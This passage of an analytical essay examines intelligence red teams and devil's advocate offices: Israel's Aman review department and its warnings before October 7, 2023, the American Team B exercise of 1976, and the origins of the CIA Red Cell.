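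The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, says the agencies indicated they would paralyze and isolate anyone who took the job. Prime ministers did not want a go-between either, and no attempt to create the post lasted long.

Aman's review department was supposed to check the quality of its analysis and present the opposite view, above all on the danger of war. Yosef Kuperwasser ran the Research Division, whose work the department criticized, for five years until 2006. He described the department's staff as very experienced officers with a reputation for unconventional thinking, and said that the division's analysts respected them. The reviewers wrote papers against the division's assessments and sent them directly to Aman's chief and all major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden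 changes for the worse that the defense establishment considered unlikely.

Aman also created the "different opinion" memo, in which any analyst could challenge the official assessment, because it had ignored the warnings of Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, before the 1973 war. Kuperwasser acknowledged in 2007 that analysts rarely wrote these memos. He suggested that the official assessment might already include their views, though analysts may also have been reluctant to contradict their superiors.

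These reforms addressed much of what had gone wrong in 1973. Dissenting analysts had been unable to get their views past Zeira, but a department with its own distribution list could have circulated those views without him. It would have been less useful against the other part of the failure, because reviewers who read the same reports as everyone else may not discover that their chief has left a listening device switched off.

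### Four ways to review an assessment

In 2023, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza published a history of the department, drawing on internal Aman documents. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from a security research institute in Tel Aviv, lists the four approaches they compare. In rough terms, the approaches work as follows:

| Approach | What the reviewers do | What their disagreement tells a reader |
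|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Argue against the main assessment | Little by itself, because they would have argued against it anyway |
| Shadow assessment | Answer the same question separately | A good deal, because they could have agreed |
| Alternative thinking | Develop other explanations or scenarios | That another outcome is possible, but not how likely it is |
| Peer review | Check the evidence and reasoning | Where the assessment is weak, but not what is true instead |

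The department Kuperwasser described in 2007 wrote both opposing assessments and worst-case scenarios, and neither necessarily reflected what its officers believed, so a reader needs to know which approach produced a paper. Sternberg and his colleagues dislike the name "devil's advocate" and prefer "red team."

They also describe how the work can damage the department, and they recommend balancing confrontation with discussion. Papers meant to shock analysts strain relations with them, and reviewers who are shut out of everyday discussions may miss facts or comment too late. Analysts are less likely to take criticism personally if reviewers talk with them first.

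The department's standing varied over five decades, partly with how much Aman's chiefs valued it. Sternberg and his colleagues found that it was most effective when the chief trusted its head, an awkward condition for an office meant to check the chief's own organization. Tamir Hayman, who ran Aman from 2018 to 2021, made the department a civilian body, but it remained part of Aman. Attempts to create similar offices in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, or a single office for all the agencies, had little success.

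### The record before 2023

The history includes accounts by four former heads or senior members of the department, each about one case: Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000, Hezbollah's C-802 missile, Syria's nuclear reactor and the Arab Spring.

Two of the four were plainly surprises. In July 2006, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship with a C-802 anti-ship missile, which the navy did not expect it to have. The uprisings that spread across the Arab world from late 2010 also caught Aman unprepared. Whatever the department wrote beforehand did not prevent either surprise. Israel discovered the Syrian reactor in time to bomb it in 2007, but spies who obtained photographs of the site deserve much of the credit.

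Sternberg and his colleagues think the department should be judged by whether it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence, which makes the main analysts explain their assumptions, and not by whether its forecasts came true. This is a fair standard for a devil's advocate, who is supposed to argue positions that often turn out to be wrong. But it makes failure hard to recognize, since almost any paper the department writes creates some competition.

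To decide how seriously to take a warning, a reader would have needed to know how many earlier warnings had been right and how many wrong. Four cases chosen for their importance can't show that. The department's worst-case papers would also have made its record look poor, because most unlikely disasters never happen. An official who had read many of these papers had some reason to treat the next warning as routine.

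Between March and July 2023, Aman also sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters warning that the bitter dispute over his plan to weaken the courts was encouraging Israel's enemies. The letters concentrated on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and did not name Gaza as a likely source of attack. Netanyahu thought the security agencies were exaggerating.

### September 2023

Two beliefs about Hamas had replaced the conception of 1973. Most senior officials thought that Israel had deterred Hamas in the fighting of May 2021, and that Hamas now cared more about governing Gaza. They also expected their intelligence sources to warn them in time if they were wrong. In September 2022, Aman's chief, Aharon Haliva, publicly predicted at least five years of quiet.

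Aman already had the outline of the attack in a Hamas plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall," to defeat the army's Gaza Division and seize towns in the south. One version reached Israeli intelligence in 2018 and another in 2022, but the army did not prepare its defenses for it. About two months before the attack, an officer in the Gaza Division noticed that Hamas was training for something very similar. The division's intelligence officer dismissed the scenario as "pompous" and did not show it to the chief of staff, who visited about a month later.

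On September 12, Hamas held a large exercise that rehearsed the whole operation. It had held similar exercises in previous years, but in December.

On September 21, the head of the review department sent out his first note. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report based on a letter he wrote that December. In the letter, he recalled challenging the basic assessment that Hamas wanted quiet. He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw the region changing, particularly through Israel's talks with Saudi Arabia on normal relations and through signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank.

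At about the same time, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Aman to reexamine its assessment of Hamas. Aman had created the department for just this sort of task. But Kuperwasser (2025), in *הסערה המושלמת*, a chapter on the "perfect storm" of failures before the attack, writes that the job went to the head of the Palestinian section in the Research Division. He found no reason to change the assessment. The Mossad reached a similar conclusion in a paper that Israel National News dates to two weeks before the attack, judging that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not want a military confrontation at that time.

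On September 26, the head of the department circulated a second note and spoke at Aman's annual strategic assessment. The next day he made the same argument at a weekly discussion led by Haliva. He later wrote that both notes had gone to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon."

In late September or early October, a noncommissioned officer known as V made a different argument. She worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Aman, and had been following Hamas's training. She emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper," according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research center. A lieutenant colonel had answered her warnings with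 "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare, an American publication on security law, describes another report, which warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior staff in Unit 8200 said they had brought that report to senior officers.

The last signs came on the night of October 6, when Hamas fighters switched on Israeli SIM cards. The Shin Bet had arranged for them to acquire the cards so that switching them on would warn of a ground attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials found a plausible explanation for each sign, mainly that similar things had happened before. According to Israel Hayom (2026), Finkelman said during the night that the army was acting cautiously to protect its sources and avoid a miscalculation. The commanders did not put their forces on alert, and the attack began at 6:29 a.m.

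### What the department's head got right

He was right that Hamas wanted a confrontation and that it would come soon. As far as his letter shows, he did not predict the date, a mass invasion or the seizure of Israeli towns, so a leader who believed him could have prepared for rocket fire or attacks from the West Bank instead.

It is uncertain whether he knew of Jericho Wall. The arguments he recalled concern Hamas's political motives, and he would probably have mentioned the plan or its rehearsals if he had known about them. His position in Aman does not mean he knew, because even some of the most senior officers were unaware of the plan. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody briefed Shlomi Binder on it while he headed the army's Operations Division, although Aman had issued a report on it in 2022. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did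 not know of it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF Military Intelligence*. V sent her warnings to a small group, so the department's head may well not have seen those either.

The three most useful warnings were therefore held separately. The review department had an argument about why Hamas would fight, V had evidence of how, and the Shin Bet's SIM cards gave a few hours' notice of when. Each was easy to dismiss on its own, and combining them into a much stronger case would have been a good task for a department that was supposed to look for the opposite conclusion.

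Some writers on the failure doubt that the department objected at all. Kuperwasser wrote that it was unknown whether the department had taken a different view on Gaza, and that if it had, it had influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph knew of no middle-ranking or senior figure who had challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. Channel 12's evidence is a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. But he gave dates and occasions, and said the notes had gone to many people who could have contradicted him, so he probably did object.

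### Scarce dissent or ignored dissent

Hanauer and Connell concluded that Israeli intelligence had few processes for alternative analysis that could credibly challenge established assumptions. That is compatible with an official critic having made the same objection four times in a week, because one small department can object without making alternative analysis common. According to Kuperwasser, analysts rarely used formal methods for testing competing explanations, did not state how confident they were, and did not try to plan as Hamas would. No one circulated a "different opinion" memo before the attack.

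No account of the devil's advocate department mentions a duty to answer its notes. The US State Department must reply to a dissent message, though the reply may be late or evasive. Aman's analysts could apparently read the devil's advocate department's notes and leave their own assessment unchanged. If the Palestinian section had been required to reply, its reply might have been no better than its answer to Finkelman, but the section would have had to address the argument about Saudi Arabia.

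Israel did have the additional assessments that the Agranat Commission had wanted. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, and all of them failed. They used similar information and methods, and only one concentrated on threats along the border. Suppose each of five bodies has a 30% chance of missing an attack. All five will miss it about once in 400 times if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the extra four add nothing.

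### Why the objection changed nothing

Kuperwasser thinks the department declined mainly because readers came to recognize that the opposing view it presented was not necessarily its own opinion. This fits the officer's experience in September. He seems to have believed his warning, but his position gave readers an easy reason to discount it. Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent bear on the same problem. Alternatively, readers may have taken him seriously but found the Research Division more convincing. The division knew more about Gaza, and his prediction was vague about what Hamas would do.

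The department's small size and place in the hierarchy also mattered, though they did not keep his objection from reaching the top. Sternberg and his colleagues warned that as the volume of information grew, such a small department was leaving more of it unreviewed. This made it harder for the department to find a neglected plan or connect V's reports with its own argument. Its place in the hierarchy also let Aman choose someone else to answer Finkelman. The person who reexamined the assessment came from the division that had produced it. Alexander George described this malfunction, in which only a plan's supporters examine its assumptions.

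The department had also lost some of its purpose. *כיצד נעלמה ההתרעה למלחמה מתפיסת הביטחון של ישראל?* by Ofer Guterman, David Siman-Tov and Ehud Eran traces how warning of war gradually ceased to be Aman's central idea. In 2015, Halevi, then Aman's chief, said that the role of intelligence in war had shifted from classic warning to supporting the forces. Kuperwasser adds that, as far as he knows, Aman had long since stopped using its list of warning signs and holding its daily discussion of them.

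The leaders' commitment to their assumption explains more, since it affected what intelligence they collected as well as how they read it. Aman had stopped recruiting agents in Gaza more than a decade earlier, and it broke up its open-source unit in 2021. Unit 8200 stopped listening to the walkie-talkies that Hamas used in its training exercises. Officials who think an enemy is deterred see little reason to fund such work, and they then receive less evidence that they are wrong. Bar-Joseph therefore calls 2023 mainly a failure of collection, unlike 1973. The distinction is useful but can be overstated, because Aman had Jericho Wall and reports of the training and misjudged them.

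Politicians shared the assumption, and some of their policies depended on it. Bar-Joseph argues that Netanyahu wanted Hamas to keep ruling Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, to avoid negotiations over a Palestinian state. According to ynet's *השפעה ישירה על החלטת חמאס* (2026), Netanyahu in July 2023 rejected the Shin Bet head's proposal for a more aggressive strategy against Hamas. After the attack, his staff wrote that the policy had been to keep Hamas in place as a restrained governing authority.

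Netanyahu gave a very different account to the state comptroller, who audits the government, saying that he had demanded the killing of Hamas's leaders and that the security chiefs had refused. ynet's *השורות שנתניהו השמיט* (2026) reports that the original documents show the reverse: Netanyahu called for calm and said that Hamas was deterred. The security chiefs had also been telling him that Hamas was deterred, so the documents do not clear them. Kuperwasser does not think that they shaped their assessment to please Netanyahu, since they openly contradicted him on other matters. He allows, however, that years of discussions with Netanyahu may have influenced it.

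### How much Hamas's deception explains

Hamas wanted Israel to believe that it preferred quiet, and it stayed out of some of Israel's clashes with Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. Israeli officers took this restraint as proof that Hamas was deterred. Hayman compared Hamas to an older brother watching a reckless younger one being taught a lesson. Hamas also kept its final decision to attack secret. Thousands of its fighters prepared for the attack, but none told Israel.

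Hanauer and Connell count Hamas's deception among the reasons for the failure. Kuperwasser calls this explanation dubious, although Hamas likes to boast of the deception. He points out that Hamas's leaders made threatening speeches, its fighters patrolled the border and rehearsed the attack, and its television station broadcast a series that showed a similar assault on a small scale. In August 2023, the Hamas leader Saleh al-Arouri publicly warned of a regional war.

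Both views are partly true. Hamas hid the timing well but made little effort to hide the training. Israeli officers already believed that the exercises were for show, so Hamas only had to avoid giving them a reason to reconsider. But Hamas could not control which Israeli reports the review department received, whereas Zeira had been able to keep information from his own government.

### The inquiries and reforms since 2025

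The army published its main inquiries on February 27, 2025. In passages that Bar-Joseph quotes, the army said that Aman had lacked important information about Hamas's strategy for years, and criticized the absence of "criticality, doubt and debate" in its analysis. The inquiry also found that dependence on one secret source had greatly reduced the weight given to other kinds of intelligence. After its own investigation, the Shin Bet recommended that the agency concentrate on terrorism and leave warnings of war to the army, according to Lawfare.

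The organizations that had failed ran these investigations themselves. A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later examined the army's work, but the government resisted calls for an independent state commission like Agranat's. The state comptroller also tried to investigate, but ערוץ 7's *חקירת מחדלי ה-7 באוקטובר* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority.

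The army gave its harshest punishment to the officer who had dismissed warnings from junior personnel. Ynetnews' *Why IDF chief's Oct. 7 accountability steps surprised no one* reports that the army removed Haliva, Finkelman and others only from reserve duty, but set out to dismiss the Gaza Division's former intelligence officer immediately. *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports that it dismissed him in September 2026. He has contested the blame, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026). His dismissal may encourage others in his position to pass warnings upward, but they may pass on so many that their superiors stop reading them.

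Aman has made early warning a priority again, according to Israel National News' *IDF Chief of Staff* (2025). In October 2026, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, presented broader changes. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that the army will base its readiness on what enemies can do instead of what it thinks they intend. It will also review its threat scenarios every six months, give regional commands a larger role in building expertise on their areas, and encourage officers to question assumptions.

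The review department shows little sign of a comparable reform. But the new rule on readiness would make its work less critical, because commanders would guard against a war with Hamas without first having to be persuaded that Hamas wants one. The army has already more than doubled the forces it assigns to readiness and reserve roles. That is expensive, and no country can prepare fully for everything its enemies could do, so someone will still have to judge which threats deserve the most troops.

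## Team B and the CIA's search for a challenge procedure in the 1970s

Both American and Israeli intelligence failed to predict the attack of October 1973. Two days before the war, the American agencies jointly reported that major fighting was unlikely, and on the day it began, the CIA wrote in a bulletin that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. Israel responded by creating its devil's advocate office. American officials spent more than a year designing an equivalent but never set it up. In 1976, for different reasons, they let outside critics challenge the official view of the Soviet Union.

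### Colby's search for an automatic challenge

William Colby had run the CIA for about a month when the 1973 Arab-Israeli war started. That autumn he told Henry Kissinger that the intelligence agencies needed to build "an automatic challenge" into their analysis.

Colby had just removed an older challenge procedure. Until 1973, the Office of National Estimates drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint forecasts for the president. Its board questioned every draft, and in practice one or more members acted as devil's advocates. Colby abolished the office and gave the work to national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that these officers had one deputy each, no staff and no collective review comparable to the board's.

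General Daniel Graham, who headed the staff that coordinated the agencies for Colby, began experimenting in January 1974. He had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He also suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, in a clearly labeled annex, to estimates that every agency approved year after year. By November, his former staff had finished a study of how to make the role permanent. The options ranged from a temporary challenger, through a panel of three or four distinguished figures, to a new office as large as the whole system of national intelligence officers.

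The study relied mainly on interviews with current and former managers of the work that the critic would challenge. Most of them opposed a permanent critic. The staff admitted that the options these managers liked best were generally the least likely to make a difference.

Some of the managers' objections were serious. The managers argued that a devil's advocate takes more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows the role is a performance. Many papers also had to be ready too quickly for a formal challenge. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, about a dissent that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, thought dissenting papers would confuse policymakers.

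Carver also wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. That is true, but a devil's advocate is worth having even if most majorities are right, as long as the remaining mistakes are serious enough. Carver partly conceded this, agreeing that analysts had to be especially careful with nearly unanimous papers and with those where an error could be disastrous.

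Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, had a better way to avoid confusing policymakers, which was to have the critic address the analysts instead. He wanted the critic to be an outsider who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current reporting.

Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. Under it, the national intelligence officers would report the main disputes behind each estimate. Carver could appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate for a paper that was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. That officer would follow the paper from start to finish and seek out other dissenters.

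Wilson's plan would have been easy to try. But it let Colby decide whether to have a critic and who it would be, even though his officers produced the estimates and he had argued against the idea. No known record shows that he acted on it. In 1977, the CIA assigned a small panel of senior experts to criticize major papers, but it created the Red Cell, a standing unit for unconventional analysis, only after the attacks of September 2001.

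### The advisory board's experiment

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, pressed for the 1976 experiment. The board believed the estimates understated the progress of Soviet nuclear weapons. In August 1975, its chairman asked President Gerald Ford for a "competitive analysis." Colby, backed by the heads of all the agencies, proposed that the board first examine the next estimate. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

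Some board members had larger aims. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who also worked on arms control talks with the Soviets, writes that several of them were helping organize what became the Committee on the Present Danger. That group opposed détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, and wanted to end negotiations on limiting nuclear weapons.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes the experiment. The analysts already writing the 1976 estimate of Soviet nuclear forces became Team A. Three B teams received the same secret data and studied Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy, and objectives. The two sides worked separately and met formally three times after the B teams wrote their first drafts. Members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the B teams.

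Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel, which is what most people mean by "Team B." It had five members, including Graham, and five advisers, including the veteran official Paul Nitze. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members "were deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates said, and nobody appointed a panel to determine whether a good case could be made that they were less threatening.

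The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that the panel agreed on its main criticism before its members began studying the evidence together. On August 18, they agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The documents ordered for their use would not all be ready until August 23, although Graham and others already knew such estimates from their government work.

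### What the objectives panel concluded

The panel argued that the agencies depended too heavily on satellites and listening devices, which revealed much about Soviet weapons but little about their purpose. Analysts filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake the panel called mirror-imaging. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and valued nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent, so analysts attributed the same view to Soviet leaders in their estimates.

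Pipes and his colleagues gave more weight to Russian history, Soviet military writings and what Soviet leaders told their own people. They concluded that those leaders wanted clear superiority over the United States and thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. The panel warned that within ten years the Soviets might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

Team B's reasoning was weakest where evidence was missing. American missile submarines rely on staying hidden, and the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to find them without using sound, such as detecting magnetism or disturbances in the water. American intelligence had not found a working system of this kind. Team B called the absence of one "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some.

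Finding nothing should have made such a system seem less likely. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the Soviets had deployed one, and American intelligence would have spotted it half the time. A search that found nothing would then lower the chance to about 18%. If the system were impossible to spot, the chance would stay at 30% rather than rise. The panel had a stronger point about the official forecast, which gave the Soviets little chance of success over the next ten years despite large gaps in what the agencies knew about Soviet research. The panel reasonably objected that the chance was not zero.

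The panel reasoned similarly about the Backfire, a new medium bomber. The question was whether the Soviets meant to use it against Europe and China or against the United States, which would probably require refueling in flight. The Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practiced refueling very little and flew the Backfire on fairly short missions. The panel acknowledged all this but argued that the bomber's real purpose might not become apparent until more were in service.

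Panel members sometimes restrained one another. In September, they discussed whether the Soviets might fire missiles on unusually low paths to shorten the warning time. According to the CIA minutes, two generals wondered why the Soviets had not pursued this. Paul Wolfowitz, one of the advisers, said that concealing important capabilities was part of Soviet philosophy. General Jasper Welch answered that the Soviets had little to gain from hiding this capability, and Graham said the agencies could expect to detect any tests. The final report has no paper on the subject.

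### How the claims held up

Garthoff compared the panel's claims with later evidence and found that nearly all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. The table gives some of the clearest examples.

| Subject | The panel in 1976 | What was later learned |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | The program would continue at a good pace | The Soviets deployed none |
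| SS-20, a medium-range missile | The Soviets could quickly convert it to reach the United States | They converted none |
| Finding submarines without sound | Possibly already in service | The threat never arose |
| Military spending | Civilian needs did not hold it back | It grew about 2% a year from 1976, with weapons purchases almost flat |

Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union was weakening and its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for radical disarmament, but that doesn't prove what his predecessors wanted in 1976. Garthoff himself says the debate about their intentions can't be fully resolved, though he has seen no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war.

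Still, the panel was right that the estimates had once been much too low. In 1964, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the real number was 1,371. In 1966, they forecast at most 1,200 by mid-1976, when there were 1,601. They had also just learned that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice as large as they had thought.

By the time the panel met, however, the official estimates had begun to err in the other direction. Every year from 1974 to 1986, they were too high on how fast the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces. There had been a far larger error of this kind in 1957, when the forecast was for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, and the Soviets turned out to have four. Because the agency had been wrong in both directions, it needed critics who could look for either mistake.

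The panel did better as a critic of methods. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), a draft review by the intelligence community's own staff, checked the panel's complaints against estimates going back to 1960. The reviewers found the panel's alternative view "asserted, not documented," and rejected the charge that analysts had gone easy on the Soviets to suit American policy. But they agreed that analysts had neglected Soviet writings and had sometimes relied on mirror-imaging. In their view, Soviet planners had considered the American idea of deterrence while Nikita Khrushchev was in power and dropped it in the mid-1960s, but analysts kept assuming it in their estimates. Garthoff disagrees. The panel claimed there was no evidence that Soviet leaders accepted American ideas of deterrence, and he calls that claim demonstrably untrue.

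### The two technical teams

The two technical teams caused much less trouble. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found real give-and-take between them and the official analysts, and thought the teams had clearly made a constructive contribution. But the committee deliberately did not judge whether anyone's estimates were correct.

Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy team at a joint meeting in September, said a missile's accuracy depended on the quality of its guidance system. His group believed Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed, although it had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19.

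The accuracy team had a point, because the estimates of the early 1970s had tended to underrate Soviet missile accuracy. After Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 went better than expected, official analysts moved closer to Team B's position, but by 1983 they realized they had gone too far. They had expected the Soviets to be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack by the early 1980s, and they later changed that date to the early 1990s. Garthoff says Team B also overestimated the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19. He does not distinguish between the panels, but the objectives panel referred readers to the accuracy team's report on this subject, so both probably made the mistake.

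Members of the air defense team said at the same meeting that Soviet defenses could probably reduce an American bomber force to 10% or 15% of its original size. They also said they didn't have enough time to evaluate all the data. Their forecast was never tested in war. Garthoff describes Soviet air defenses as ineffective against American strategic bombers, which suggests the team overrated them, but the evidence is weaker than it is for missile accuracy.

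The technical teams probably caused less dispute because both sides could argue about measurements instead of Soviet motives. This improved the discussions but apparently did not make the forecasts accurate.

### Who chose the critics

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside reviews but concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" its outcome. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had a procedure for dissent and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

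Anne Cahn made a similar charge in the title of her history of the episode, *Killing Détente: The Right Attacks the CIA* (1998). *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the episode "the trillion dollar experiment" and asks whether the outsiders contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. They may have helped change the political mood, especially since their conclusions leaked to the press in December 1976. But Garthoff finds that they had little direct effect on later estimates, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave Americans a much more obvious reason to raise defense spending.

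Two senators on the committee defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimates, since the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. A similar panel in 1962, he wrote, might have been made up of people who had doubted the earlier forecasts of a huge Soviet missile force. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee could not judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He was right, but the panel's worst problem turned out to be its own inaccuracy. The panel also does poorly on Moynihan's test of how well a line of argument predicts events.

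Team B still has defenders. NIPP, an American defense policy institute, says Team B identified errors, such as mirror-imaging, that American analysts still make. NIPP's published excerpt from Team B's report omits the sentence about the deliberate selection of its members, marking the cut with an ellipsis.

Readers can use that sentence to judge how much weight to give the panel's agreement. If experts on the Soviet Union were evenly divided over whether the estimates were too mild, ten chosen at random would all say yes only about once in 1,000 times, so their agreement would be striking, whereas ten chosen because they already thought so would agree every time. The advisory board thought the estimates were too mild and helped to choose people who shared that opinion. Bush could still learn something from the panel's arguments, but he could learn little from its verdict that he could not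 have learned from the board.

Pipes's panel had a devil's advocate's task, but its members believed the case they made. The name "competitive analysis" obscured this task by implying that the panel could have reached either answer, and many readers took its case for an independent assessment.

The committee recommended that future panels be broadly representative. This would make the verdict more informative, but a balanced panel may settle on a bland compromise, which was part of Moynihan's complaint about the official process. Appointing two panels, one to argue that an estimate is too mild and the other that it is too alarming, would avoid both problems but cost more. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended contrarian teams but said they must not simply take a harder line, as Team B had.

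Team B itself recommended bringing in a team of outside critics perhaps every second year, with different members each time, but did not specify who should choose them. It also wanted every major estimate to include a review of how earlier estimates on the subject had turned out, prepared by people who had not written those earlier estimates. A president who received such a record for both the critics and the agencies could see which had been right more often, regardless of who had appointed the critics.

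## The CIA Red Cell and other standing red teams

The CIA created the Red Cell two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Unlike Team B, which disbanded after writing its reports, the Red Cell is a permanent unit. It writes short, deliberately unconventional papers for senior officials.

### How the Red Cell began

Around midnight on September 12, the CIA's director, George Tenet, called two senior officials to his office. The White House was sure that more attacks were coming. According to an account that the blog Isegoria reposted, Tenet asked for a group that would tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, one of the two officials, set up the group the next morning with two senior analysts.

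The CIA had little practice at challenging its own analysis. A 2005 review by its inspector general found that before the attacks, the main group of analysts in its Counterterrorism Center had produced only one piece of alternative analysis, meaning work that questions the main assessment or explores other explanations. The analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury." William Colby had tried and failed to set up a regular challenge procedure in the 1970s, though Marchio, in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, credits the lessons of that attempt with helping to bring about the Red Cell.

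Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, described the unit at the book's launch, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*. It began with six or seven people. Tenet deliberately left out terrorism experts because, Zenko explained, experts know a subject in great detail but are the least likely to see it in a new way. The first members included junior and senior CIA analysts, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a case officer, whose normal job was to recruit spies. Only one member specialized in the Middle East.

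However, people who don't know a subject don't necessarily have a different outlook on it. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early Red Cell was too male and too white, and that it missed perspectives from the developing world.

Analysts usually join the Red Cell for only a few years. Mark Henshaw, who later wrote a novel about the unit, spent three years there, according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*. One advantage of turnover is that people who don't plan to stay can speak more freely. The head of a similar team at Britain's Ministry of Defence told Zenko that his best red teamer was an American undergraduate who stayed four months and spoke to generals as nobody else did. Zenko doubts she would have done so if she had wanted a career there.

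The early papers were three-page memos with titles such as "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy." "The View from Usama's Cave" speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking. The Red Cell later covered most regions and subjects. A March 2010 memo that has become public warned that the NATO mission in Afghanistan could not count on West Europeans staying apathetic about the war.

Most joint intelligence papers need the agreement of several agencies, which tends to remove anything surprising. Dissenters can add footnotes, but Zenko says most policymakers don't read them. Red Cell papers need only one person's approval, and that person almost never turns one down. They also carry a distinctive stamp, so readers know they are speculation and not the agency's forecast. Readers of papers from Israel's devil's advocate office had more trouble telling what the writers believed.

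The stamp can lead readers to take the Red Cell's papers less seriously. Richard Haass, who read them as a State Department official, suggested that a unit known as a red team is easy to dismiss as a bunch of gadflies. Zenko agreed that readers come to expect the Red Cell to be different and get used to it.

### What effect the papers had

Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defense secretary, and Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's second national security advisor, both told Zenko that they read every Red Cell paper they received. They said the papers made them think differently, "even if for a moment." Many dissenters have less effect than that, but neither man is on record as naming a decision that a paper changed.

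Philip Mudd, a senior official in the Counterterrorism Center, didn't object to the papers but would ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" An officer had raised the same problem with Colby's plan in the 1970s. A memo about an imagined attack on the banking system doesn't show how likely the attack is, so it is hard to know how much to spend on preventing it.

Outsiders can't easily measure the papers' effect, because most are secret and officials read them alongside many others. If a memo describes an attack that never happens, it may have prompted better defenses, or nobody may have planned the attack. Zenko asked everyone he interviewed how they knew when a red team had made a difference. He concluded that red teaming always changes how people see a problem, but that the change often fades once they return to their desks. "Always" is probably too strong, since his evidence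 is mostly the recollections of people who do this work or receive it.

Fishbein and Treverton (2004), in *Rethinking “Alternative Analysis” to Address Transnational Threats*, offer a reason for the fading. People are less likely to remember information that conflicts with what they expect, so a single challenge may have little lasting effect. They recommend small, frequent exercises, such as a "pre-mortem," in which analysts imagine that they have failed to warn of an attack and work out how it happened. They cite a New England hospital where surgical teams began to review aloud every possible cause of a patient's breathing problems, which greatly reduced errors. But an analyst may wait years for the kind of feedback that surgeons get within minutes.

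The CIA has also tried to time Red Cell papers to the president's schedule, since officials ignore papers on problems that don't worry them yet. This probably gets the papers more readers, but it also steers the unit toward subjects already on the agenda, where a surprise is less likely.

### The 2004 act and Directive 203

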